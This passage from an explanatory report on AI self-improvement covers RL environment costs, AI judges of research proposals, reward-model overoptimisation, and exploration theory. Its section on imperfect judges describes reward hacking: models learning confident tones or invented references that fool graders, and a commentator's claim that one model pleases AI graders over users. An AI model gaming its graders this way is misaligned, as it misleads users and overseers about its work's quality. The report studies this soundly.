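Specialised startups build many of the environments. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also build them. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes a legal environment that lawyers from top firms helped to build. AI laboratories also have their own teams, which saves paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Some software companies, which know their own products best, work with laboratories, but others resist. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping tool.

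| Item | Typical price in Barber and Denain's FAQ |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 a task, that would buy half a million tasks, ignoring the cost of the environments themselves. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. But a task costs about as much to use as to buy. Mechanize, one of the startups, estimates that laboratories spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training, so a cheap, faulty task can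 waste more money than it saves.

The interviews only partly support the idea that a shortage of experts limits supply. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that the difficult part is managing them and controlling quality. A researcher complained that it is hard to find people to oversee the work and to make sure that contractors aren't simply using a language model to do it. Money alone won't quickly fix that, because a larger workforce needs more supervisors, who are already scarce.

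The shortage of experts may get worse as models improve. The best public models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and fewer people can write or check such tasks. If a second expert has to test one and charges $100 an hour, the test alone costs $2,700, more than the usual price of a whole task. Laboratories can partly get around this problem with data better than any human could supply, but only where a reliable verifier exists.

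### Can AI models do the judging?

An AI judge costs little and is available at any hour. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a short list of written principles. The model replaced people in judging whether answers were harmful, but people still judged helpfulness. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback for training models to summarise text. Compared with summaries from the starting model, people preferred those from a model trained on AI feedback 71% of the time and those from a model trained on human feedback 73% of the time.

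For some everyday tasks, AI models can already replace most human labels. Rubrics extend this to expert work, since a lawyer can list once what a good contract review must mention and a model can apply the list to thousands of attempts. It is much less clear that a model can judge work for which experts have no reliable list, such as deciding which research is worth doing, which is the judgement self-improvement needs most.

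*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this directly for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests overlook. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

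The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which researchers had strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal appeared. They estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

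The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none of them was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% around 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is only narrowly above chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and was the only model tested that improved with extra reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring one proposal at a time.

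Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though only 18 pairs were suitable for that test. Examples of experts' preferences helped some models but not others, and the models often inferred crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

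The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and may be wrong about which project would succeed. A model with better judgement than the experts could therefore score badly. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because changing the order of the proposals affected the models' answers.

The study also shows how much expert time this kind of data takes. Based on the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, the researchers spent about 90 hours judging and discussing to produce 92 usable comparisons, or about one bit per hour of expert time. At that rate, the 20,000 choices in the DeepMind experiment would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

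AI judges do better when they have information that the model they are judging lacks. The Claude judge in Anthropic's test of research judgement, described earlier, could see how each session ended before it compared the suggested next steps. A judge with test results or a reference solution has a similar advantage. Giving a judge this advantage on an untried research proposal would mean running the experiment, which takes far more resources than asking for an opinion.

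### Why an imperfect judge eventually stops helping

A judge that is right most of the time can still be a poor target for training, because the more answers a developer searches for the highest score, the more likely they are to pick one that the judge has wrongly scored highly. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is bad but has some feature, perhaps a confident tone or an invented reference, that makes the judge score it above every honest answer. If the developer takes the highest-scoring of ten answers, the chance of getting a bad one is 1%. With the same judge, the chance rises to 63% for a thousand answers and over 99% for five thousand.

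Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way, because it makes whatever scores well more common. In RLHF the KL penalty is supposed to limit this. Li and Yan give the policy that would result if training ran to its optimum:

new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(r/β)

Reported values of β for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, are around 0.01 to 0.02. At the optimum for a β of 0.02, a reward 0.14 higher multiplies an answer's probability relative to other answers by e^7, or about 1,100. If all other answers had equal rewards, an answer that started at one in a thousand would appear more than half the time. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.14 means only a 53.5% chance of winning a comparison, and an error of that size in a reward model would be hard to notice. Real training stops well before this optimum, which is one reason it works.

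Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised a policy against the smaller ones. The policy's score from the small model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed

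d × (a − c × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and c are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = a/2c, and by d = a/c all the improvement has gone. More labels or a larger reward model allowed more optimisation before the decline, but did not remove it.

Something like this may be affecting current models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and he doesn't show that training against AI graders caused the problem.

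More human judgement can correct a reward model's mistakes if it comes at the right time. In offline RLHF, people compare only answers from the starting model, so they never see the tricks that the policy learns later. In online methods, people keep comparing the current model's answers, so they can reject a trick once it becomes common, and the reward model can learn from their choice. This only works if people can recognise the trick. To judge a long mathematical argument or a research plan, they may need help from the same kind of model that wrote it.

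## Can reinforcement learning discover what the starting model never does?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so it can fail to teach a skill if none of the model's attempts succeed. This can happen even in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers almost without error.

The reason lies in the advantage that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method described earlier, calculates for each attempt:

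advantage = the attempt's reward − the average reward of its group

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average, so every advantage is 0 and the group doesn't change the model. This is true even if some attempts came close to the right answer, because the method only compares their scores.

Models often fail every attempt at a hard problem. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents, which may take many steps before getting feedback on whether they succeeded.

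### How many successes does a model need?

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text puzzle to measure how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning misses it. They knew the best choice at every step. Obstacles block the way out of a room, and each has two tools beside it. A locked chest, for example, has a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. The player earns a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit.

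After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

The team trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched tools with the probability the formula gives. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then made the better choice more common in both cases, lowering the first figure to 10% and raising the second to 77%.

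The researchers next made the right move rare by having another scripted player play most of the training games. This player kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to win. Depending on the mix of players, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions in the games were a switch after two failures. Each reinforcement learning run then made 102,400 attempts, and the team tested it on nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool.

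Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. All 90 runs failed when the switch made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the training games. Training even made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn the skill. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches tools and wins. If each attempt has probability q of doing so, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and the expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all groups. A run with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning the skill, a run with 35 had a 50% chance, and a run with 80 had a 90% chance.

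When groups are small, two successes rarely land in the same group, so the count is nearly the same as the number of successes. In 102,400 attempts, a success chance of 1 in 3,000 gives about 34 successes and roughly even odds of learning. A chance of 1 in 30,000 gives about 3 successes and, according to the team's fitted curve, around a 2% chance of learning. These success chances are averages over all problems. Since only 5% of the problems have a changed lock, 1 in 3,000 overall means about 1 in 150 on the problems where switching can win.

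Large groups waste some of the successes. In groups of 256, the same 102,400 attempts make only 400 groups, of which about 20 have a changed lock. At 1 in 150 per attempt, about 16 of those 20 would contain at least one winner. Many would contain several, but the extra winners add little because the first already makes the group's update favour the hammer. In the experiment, when the switch was most common, 9 out of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4 or 16, and only 1 out of 10 with groups of 256.

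The count also explains why a larger budget could make an apparently impossible skill learnable. When the switch appeared in 1 in 232 training decisions, the standard budget produced too few successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave 20 more runs four or eight times that budget, and 15 of them learned to switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. They estimate that if the switch were ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have an even chance of learning it.

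Spending that budget in one long run helps because a model's chance of success can grow before the skill becomes visible. When the team split a fixed budget into eight shorter runs, each restarting from the original model, the skill appeared in at least one run for 3 out of 10 starting models, versus 9 out of 10 with one continuous run.

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers think it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. Because all the rules share that pattern, success on any of them would strengthen the habit, although nobody has looked inside the models to confirm this. If the researchers are right, a model needs enough successes overall to learn a skill, but it doesn't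 need one in every situation where the skill applies.

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and this training method. Lower learning rates, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and a first attempt to repeat the work with a 7-billion-parameter model stalled because that model could not reliably play whole games. Across twelve changes to the method, the number of successful groups consistently predicted learning better than the number of attempts or the number of different problems.

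### Coverage and the base-model barrier

A model that gives good answers a reasonable probability has good coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define this by drawing a prompt and an answer from the distribution behind the training data and comparing two probabilities:

Cov(N) = chance that (answer's probability in the data) / (its probability under the model) ≥ N

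A low value is good. Suppose the data contains two equally common answers to a prompt, and the model gives one of them a probability of 40% and the other 0.01%. The ratios are 1.25 and 5,000. Only the second is above 100, and that answer makes up half the data, so Cov(100) is 0.5. In around a hundred tries, the model will probably never produce that answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where a model writes N answers and a verifier picks the best. They also prove the coverage principle, which is that ordinary next-word prediction tends to produce good coverage, even for long answers. The proofs assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the data's distribution exactly, and that the data includes good answers to the task reasonably often. So the principle explains how a model picks up the skills in its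 data, but gives no reason to expect skills that the data lacks. For GRPO, the paper says only that researchers believe some form of coverage is necessary.

A harsher result comes from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. If the base model gives the right answer a probability α, they show that a simple form of reinforcement learning can bring the error on such prompts down to ε with a number of reward checks on the order of

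(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the right tokens stand out from the wrong ones. This is manageable when α is 1 in 1,000. The trouble comes from prompts on which the model does no better than random guessing. If those make up 5% of all prompts, getting the overall error well below 5% means solving some of them, and in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

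A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each could take up to 10^20 tries if it only opens when every dial is right, but at most 200 if each dial clicks at its correct digit. A process reward, which checks an answer after every token, works like the click, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that it removes the exponential growth in the number of tries.

This limit, called the base model barrier, depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and that the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else. It also assumes that training adjusts only the model's final layer, on top of fixed features, and that some setting of that layer scores every correct next token above all the alternatives by at least γ. The limit is a worst-case result, so it shows that some problems are this hard, not that typical ones are. Real tasks often have many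 acceptable answers, and in the key-and-hammer puzzle a success on one rule helped with the others.

Reinforcement learning can also fail when the starting model has good coverage, because that coverage can disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. Basic reinforcement learning still makes that answer extremely rare for a long time, even as the average reward keeps rising. This can happen because a more common answer with a slightly lower reward gains probability faster and crowds out the best one. Penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model prevents this if the reference is regularly reset to the latest version of the model, but not if it stays fixed at the base model.

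### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only sharpen them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, which researchers often call sharpening. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

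Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it rarely got right. The team also found that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

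Sharpening can still be very valuable, because a user who asks once gains little from a correct answer that appears in one attempt out of 200. Improvements in accuracy also compound over long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. Someone who measured only whole tasks might call this a new ability, even though it would count as sharpening when measured step by step.

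The best-known counterexample uses a puzzle that no model could have seen. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on a 2010 game about factories that sort robots. Their starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in one family within 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched back to a pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, or some 350,000 attempts, before rising suddenly to nearly 100%.

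A model that fails 128 times on each of 100 test problems could still have a true success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000, so the skill may have been very rare at the start rather than absent. But pass/fail training alone had stalled, so the partial credit made a difference. In another family of programming tasks, models applied what they had learned to harder versions and new combinations, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

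*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, August 2026) directly varied how likely a model was to succeed before training. In one task, the model had to produce a particular film quote and received a pass/fail reward. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9%, one that began at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that began at zero stayed there. Another task was a single competition mathematics problem, which a 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 3.9% of the time. Pass/fail training raised this to 10%, while training in which an AI judge gave partial credit for five components of a known solution raised it to 92%.

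Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model. The mathematics result doesn't quite show this, since 3.9% means five correct answers in 128 attempts. They also trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer. Partial credit taught this version some of the intermediate steps, but its success rate on the problem was still 0%. The study gives good evidence that denser rewards make it much easier to build on rare successes, and weaker evidence that these rewards work when the model never succeeds.

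In November 2026, Qu argued in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but in 9,600 attempts none of them solved a problem that mixed the two. Qu then gave some of the models 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems before starting reinforcement learning. The figures show the success rate on one attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

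| Worked examples of mixed problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

Gemma's gain without examples did not come from nothing. The training logs showed that before reinforcement learning, it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Successes could have been as rare as 1 in 21,000 attempts, and the 9,600 attempts on the test problems had produced none. The other two models could do both operations equally well but learned nothing.

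*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After a model had seen examples of two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended its skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, although it had all the separate skills. Yuan and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine known skills without examples of the combination. Rare early successes like Gemma's might explain the difference, but nobody has checked.

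When developers apply reinforcement learning may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tried it on a 1-billion-parameter model at several points during pretraining. By Qu's account, using it directly raised the model's success rate with many attempts as well as with one, whereas using it after training on worked answers mainly sharpened the model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes it as debated whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities. But the experiments conflict less than the claims do, because in nearly all of them pass/fail training worked when the model sometimes succeeded, but not when it almost never did.

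### Where a first success can come from

A model therefore needs some way to make its first successes at a new skill common enough to reinforce. The most direct way is to train it on demonstrations from human experts or a stronger model, and even a few can help a lot. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts at each problem to find the edge of its ability. They then had a teacher model write worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, trained the model on them, and applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

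A demonstration can help a model even if it is incomplete. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), giving a model the first part of a solution raised its average reward on hard mathematics problems from 0.091 to as much as 0.790, depending on how much of the solution it received. As the model improves, a developer can make the problems harder by giving it less of the solution. *POPE* (2026) uses short openings from human-written solutions, because a model that receives most of the solution may not learn anything it can use without help.

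Easier tasks can also give a model somewhere to start, and the model may be able to write them itself. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote simpler problems related to ones it found hard. On average, 77% of its attempts at the simpler problems gave the same answer, compared with 54% on the originals, so a majority vote could more often stand in for an answer key. But on the hard problems where the model had a majority answer, that answer was correct only 69% of the time.

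Denser rewards let a model learn from failed attempts, but somebody has to know which partial results deserve credit. Test cases make this easy for programs. In the competition problem, the judge needed the main steps of a known solution. Partial credit can also lead a model to settle on a second-best solution, as in the case Huang and colleagues constructed. This may be why Sun's team had to return to a pass/fail reward to get fully working programs.

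In self-improvement, the hardest skills to teach would be those that no person or AI system has yet shown, because nobody can demonstrate them. If the steps toward such a skill are unknown, nobody can reliably reward partial progress either. The remaining options are to train on easier tasks first and to use a larger budget. Easier tasks can greatly extend what a model can do, because each skill that training makes reliable becomes a starting point for the next. Leading models should also start with far more skills to build on than the small models in these experiments, since they have learned from much more data.

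Laboratories can make up for a shortage of data by using more computing power to run more attempts. Suppose that a useful kind of research idea comes up once in 3,000 attempts, that each idea takes 10 processor-hours to test, and that about 35 successes are enough, as in the key-and-hammer puzzle. The roughly 100,000 attempts would take a million processor-hours, or about four days on 10,000 processors. If the idea came up once in 30,000 attempts, the same processors would need about six weeks. Leading laboratories could manage either, but only for ideas that can be tested in small experiments. They could not run 100,000 trials of an idea whose benefit appears only in a full-scale model, because training one such model took about three months in 2025.

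## Must a system explore its environment in advance, or can it explore as it goes?

A robot that will work in a laboratory has to learn how the equipment responds to its actions. In pre-exploration, the robot gathers broad experience before anyone has chosen its tasks, then learns every task from that experience alone. In online exploration, it gathers experience while it learns and uses each batch to decide what to gather next. Self-improvement might go much faster after pre-exploration, because learning would then need computing power but no further contact with the environment.

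Theorists compare the two using four quantities:

- S is the number of states, meaning distinct situations the system can be in.
- A is the number of actions it can choose from in each state.
- H is the length of an episode, which is one complete attempt, counted in actions.
- e is the accuracy, or how far the final policy's average reward may fall below the best possible.

Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1. The maximum total reward for an episode of 20 actions is therefore 20, so e = 1 allows a shortfall of 5% of that maximum.

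### The price of being ready for any task

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines pre-exploration as a precise problem. In the first phase, the system acts in the environment and records what happens, but receives no reward. It then loses access to the environment and receives a reward function, which sets the reward for each action in each state. From its records, the system must compute a policy within e of the best one. The records must be good enough for every possible reward function, even one chosen by an adversary.

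Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, pretend that the whole task is to be in that state at that step. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this pretend task and keep the policies it tries, changing them to act at random once they reach the target.
2. Pool the policies from all the pretend tasks. Repeatedly pick one at random, run it and record the episode.
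3. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and use these proportions as estimates of the true probabilities.
4. When the reward function arrives, compute the best policy for the estimated probabilities.

The third step produces a simple world model. The algorithm can ignore states that every policy reaches very rarely or never, because they hardly affect any policy's average reward.

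Jin and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a system needs at least S²AH²/e² episodes to be ready for any task. Learning one task that is known from the start takes about SAH²/e², so not knowing the task multiplies the number of episodes by S, the number of states. With a known task, the system only needs to estimate how much reward each action leads to on average, and the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on how many next states are possible. To be ready for any task, it must estimate the probabilities of all the next states, because a later reward function could make any combination of them valuable.

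Suppose that the laboratory robot has 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 actions per episode, and that e = 1:

- One known task: 1,000 × 10 × 20² = 4 million episodes
- Any task: 1,000² × 10 × 20² = 4 billion episodes

At 30 seconds per episode, that is about 4 robot-years compared with about 3,800. A thousand robots could finish the first job in a day and a half but would need nearly four years for the second.

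These figures are only rough orders of magnitude. For a robot like this one, Jin and colleagues' proof covers e up to 1/4, where both figures would be 16 times as high. Their own algorithm is guaranteed to work only with much more data than the lower limit, but later methods have largely closed that gap. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that pre-exploration needs H times as much data if the environment's rules can change from one step to the next. Learning a known task then also needs H times as much, so the ratio stays at 1,000.

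By these formulas, pre-exploration takes as much data as learning 1,000 tasks separately. A company that wanted to teach the robot a dozen jobs would do better to teach them one at a time, but exploring first might be better if it expected to teach tens of thousands. The real break-even point is probably higher than 1,000 tasks, because experience from one job can often help with the next.

### Does a list of likely tasks help?

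Few laboratories need a robot that is ready for every reward function. Reward-agnostic exploration assumes that the task will come from a limited list. The system then needs accurate averages for the tasks on that list, rather than accurate estimates of every probability, which should remove most of the need for extra data.

The theory supports this only at very high accuracy. Ridel and Cohen's method needs about

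H³SA/e² + H⁴S²A/e

episodes when the rules can change from step to step. The first term is the cost of one known task. The second still contains S², and it is the larger of the two unless e is below 1/(SH), which is 1/20,000 for the laboratory robot.

At e = 1, the first term is 80 million and the second is 1.6 trillion. The second term alone is far more than the 80 billion episodes that the best method needs to prepare for any task. An older method for limited lists, which Ridel and Cohen include in their comparison, needs H⁵SA/e², or 32 billion episodes. For this robot, the proven benefit of having a list is therefore a factor of 2.5, rather than the 1,000 that the first term alone would give.

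The true benefit could be much larger, since nobody has shown that the second term is unavoidable. Ridel and Cohen made that term far smaller than in the best earlier result by replacing many pretend tasks with a single run. In that run, an action the system has tried n times in a state earns a pretend reward of 1/(c + n), where c is a constant, so rarely tried actions earn the largest rewards.

### When the learner can generalise

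All these figures are for systems that learn nothing about one state from experience in another. A robot like this that had learned how a cup slides from one spot on a table would have to start again for a spot a centimetre away.

Language models show that this assumption can greatly overstate how much data a system needs. As Jiang (2025) notes in *The Era of Exploration*, a language model's state is the text so far, and its actions are the possible next tokens. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens, so by the formula for unstructured states, reinforcement learning would be hopeless. Yet language models in the experiments described earlier learned new skills within a few hundred thousand attempts, because a trained network treats similar texts in similar ways.

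Theorists have studied a simple form of generalisation called a linear Markov decision process. In this model, d known numbers, called features, describe each combination of state and action. For a robot, they might include the weight of an object and the force of a push. Both the reward and the probabilities of the next states are weighted sums of these features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) showed that d³H⁶/e² episodes are enough to prepare for any task of this kind, however many states and actions there are.

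*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reduced this to d²H⁵/e² and proved that even one known task can require d²H²/e². Both expressions contain d², so adding features to the environment no longer increases the number of episodes needed to prepare for every task relative to the number needed for one. With 10 features, the laboratory robot would need between 40,000 and 320 million episodes, whether it had a thousand states or a trillion. Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a similar saving for another kind of structure, in which the rewards can follow any pattern. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended the theory to more flexible learners.

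The saving depends on having the right features. Wang and colleagues also studied a case where the features can express how valuable each action is under the best policy, but may not describe how the environment responds. Pre-exploration can then take an exponential number of episodes, even in an environment with no randomness, although learning a single known task in such an environment does not. Pre-exploration also no longer needs exponentially many episodes if the system has a simulator that it can start from any state.

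Real robots have to learn useful features from data, rather than starting with a short list of perfect ones. How much a robot must explore in advance therefore depends partly on how much it has already learned elsewhere.

### What a fixed data set cannot teach

Developers often have to use data that someone else collected for another purpose, such as hospital records or factory logs. Training a policy on such data without collecting more is called offline reinforcement learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes this as inheriting coverage, whereas in pre-exploration a system builds its own coverage by collecting data.

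The concentrability coefficient measures how well the inherited data covers a good policy. It compares how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action with how often that combination appears in the data, and takes the largest ratio. If the best policy uses a certain action in half its episodes but the action appears in only one in 200 episodes in the data, the coefficient is at least 100, and the amount of data needed can grow by a similar factor. If the action never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

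*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses the example of a mediocre doctor who always gives a certain patient the same treatment. More records from this doctor would help estimate more precisely how well that treatment works, but would never show whether another treatment was better.

One method's shortfall from the best policy has two parts. The first is ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as the data grows. The second is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the best policy has already taken an action not recorded in the data. If the best policy has a 30% chance of taking such an action halfway through a 20-step episode, the second part is about 3 points of reward out of 20, even with unlimited data.

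Methods that learn from fixed data usually protect against these gaps through pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the records cover poorly. This is sensible in a hospital, but it makes a system less likely to try anything new.

In theory, though, it is enough for a data set to cover the states and actions that one optimal policy would use, so a narrow set of expert demonstrations can be more useful than a much larger set of mediocre ones. A neural network may also correctly predict the result of an unrecorded action from data on similar ones, but nobody can confirm the prediction without trying the action.

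### Exploring in a few large rounds

A system can also combine the two approaches. It collects a large batch of data with one policy, learns as much as possible from it, and uses the improved policy to collect the next batch. This suits fields where data is easy to gather but the policy is slow to change, for instance because doctors or engineers must test every new version before anyone uses it.

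Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting the different policies a system uses to collect data. By this measure, one standard method needed 100,000 to a million policies to learn the usual tests with simulated robots. Their method learned four simulated robots' tasks in 5 to 10 rounds of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each.

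After every round, the method trained several networks to predict the robot's next state, used them to generate imaginary rollouts, and trained a new policy on those rollouts. The new policy started as an imitation of the one that had collected the latest data and changed only in small steps, which kept it close to situations where the predictions were reliable. Other methods often made little progress when limited to so few rounds. But the standard method needed substantially less data in total when it could update its policy at every step.

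Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of rounds can't always be reduced to a small constant. In the worst case, a system that collects N episodes per round in an environment with d features needs at least on the order of

H / log_d(NH)

rounds. They illustrate the reason with the video game Breakout, in which a player knocks down a wall of bricks. A beginner never sees the screen with most of the bricks gone, so it can't learn how to play from there until it has learned how to reach that point. Each round extends its knowledge only a little further into the game.

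Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and 10 features, and the system collects a million episodes in each round. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 111 rounds. Collecting a thousand times as much data in each round only reduces this to 83.

Pre-exploration has the same problem, since a robot can't explore a room before it has learned to open the door. Yin and colleagues describe a pre-exploration method for unstructured states that takes 2H rounds, or 40 for the laboratory robot. If people needed a week to check each new policy, those rounds would take at least nine months. Extra robots would collect the data sooner but wouldn't shorten the checks.

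*A Tutorial* (2025) observes that most practical algorithms still change their policy almost as often as they collect data, rather than in a few rounds. In a small experiment, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divided the same 50,000 episodes into between 10 and 5,000 updates. Fewer, larger rounds generally slowed methods that discarded old data. A method that reused old data did better than every version of these methods on at least one of the two tasks, although their settings were not tuned for each batch size.

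### What this means for self-improvement

If pre-exploration worked well enough, a company could run thousands of robots for a few years and then let its AI systems learn new physical skills entirely inside a data centre. With online exploration, each new skill would require more real-world trials, which would limit the speed of progress and could make that progress easier for outsiders to see, as a later section discusses.

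Pre-exploration would probably be less final than the theory suggests, because the theory assumes a fixed environment and successful self-improvement would keep changing the environment. A new manufacturing process or kind of robot hand creates states that no earlier system could have reached.

The theory also assumes that the records contain everything a later task might depend on. If a factory's robots record positions and forces but not corrosion, nobody can later use those records to train a policy that prevents corrosion. The most plausible form of pre-exploration is therefore a large initial effort followed by smaller rounds whenever the technology changes. The size of those rounds would depend on how well the system generalises from what it already knows.

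Much of the environment that matters for AI software research is already inside the data centre. When Claude tries to make a training program faster, it explores as it goes by running the program, which takes a processor and very little time. The research could still be slow if it needed many rounds in sequence. Ten full-scale training runs of three months each would take two and a half years if each run depended on the result of the one before, even if the company had enough processors to do all ten at once.

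### Is pretraining a form of pre-exploration?

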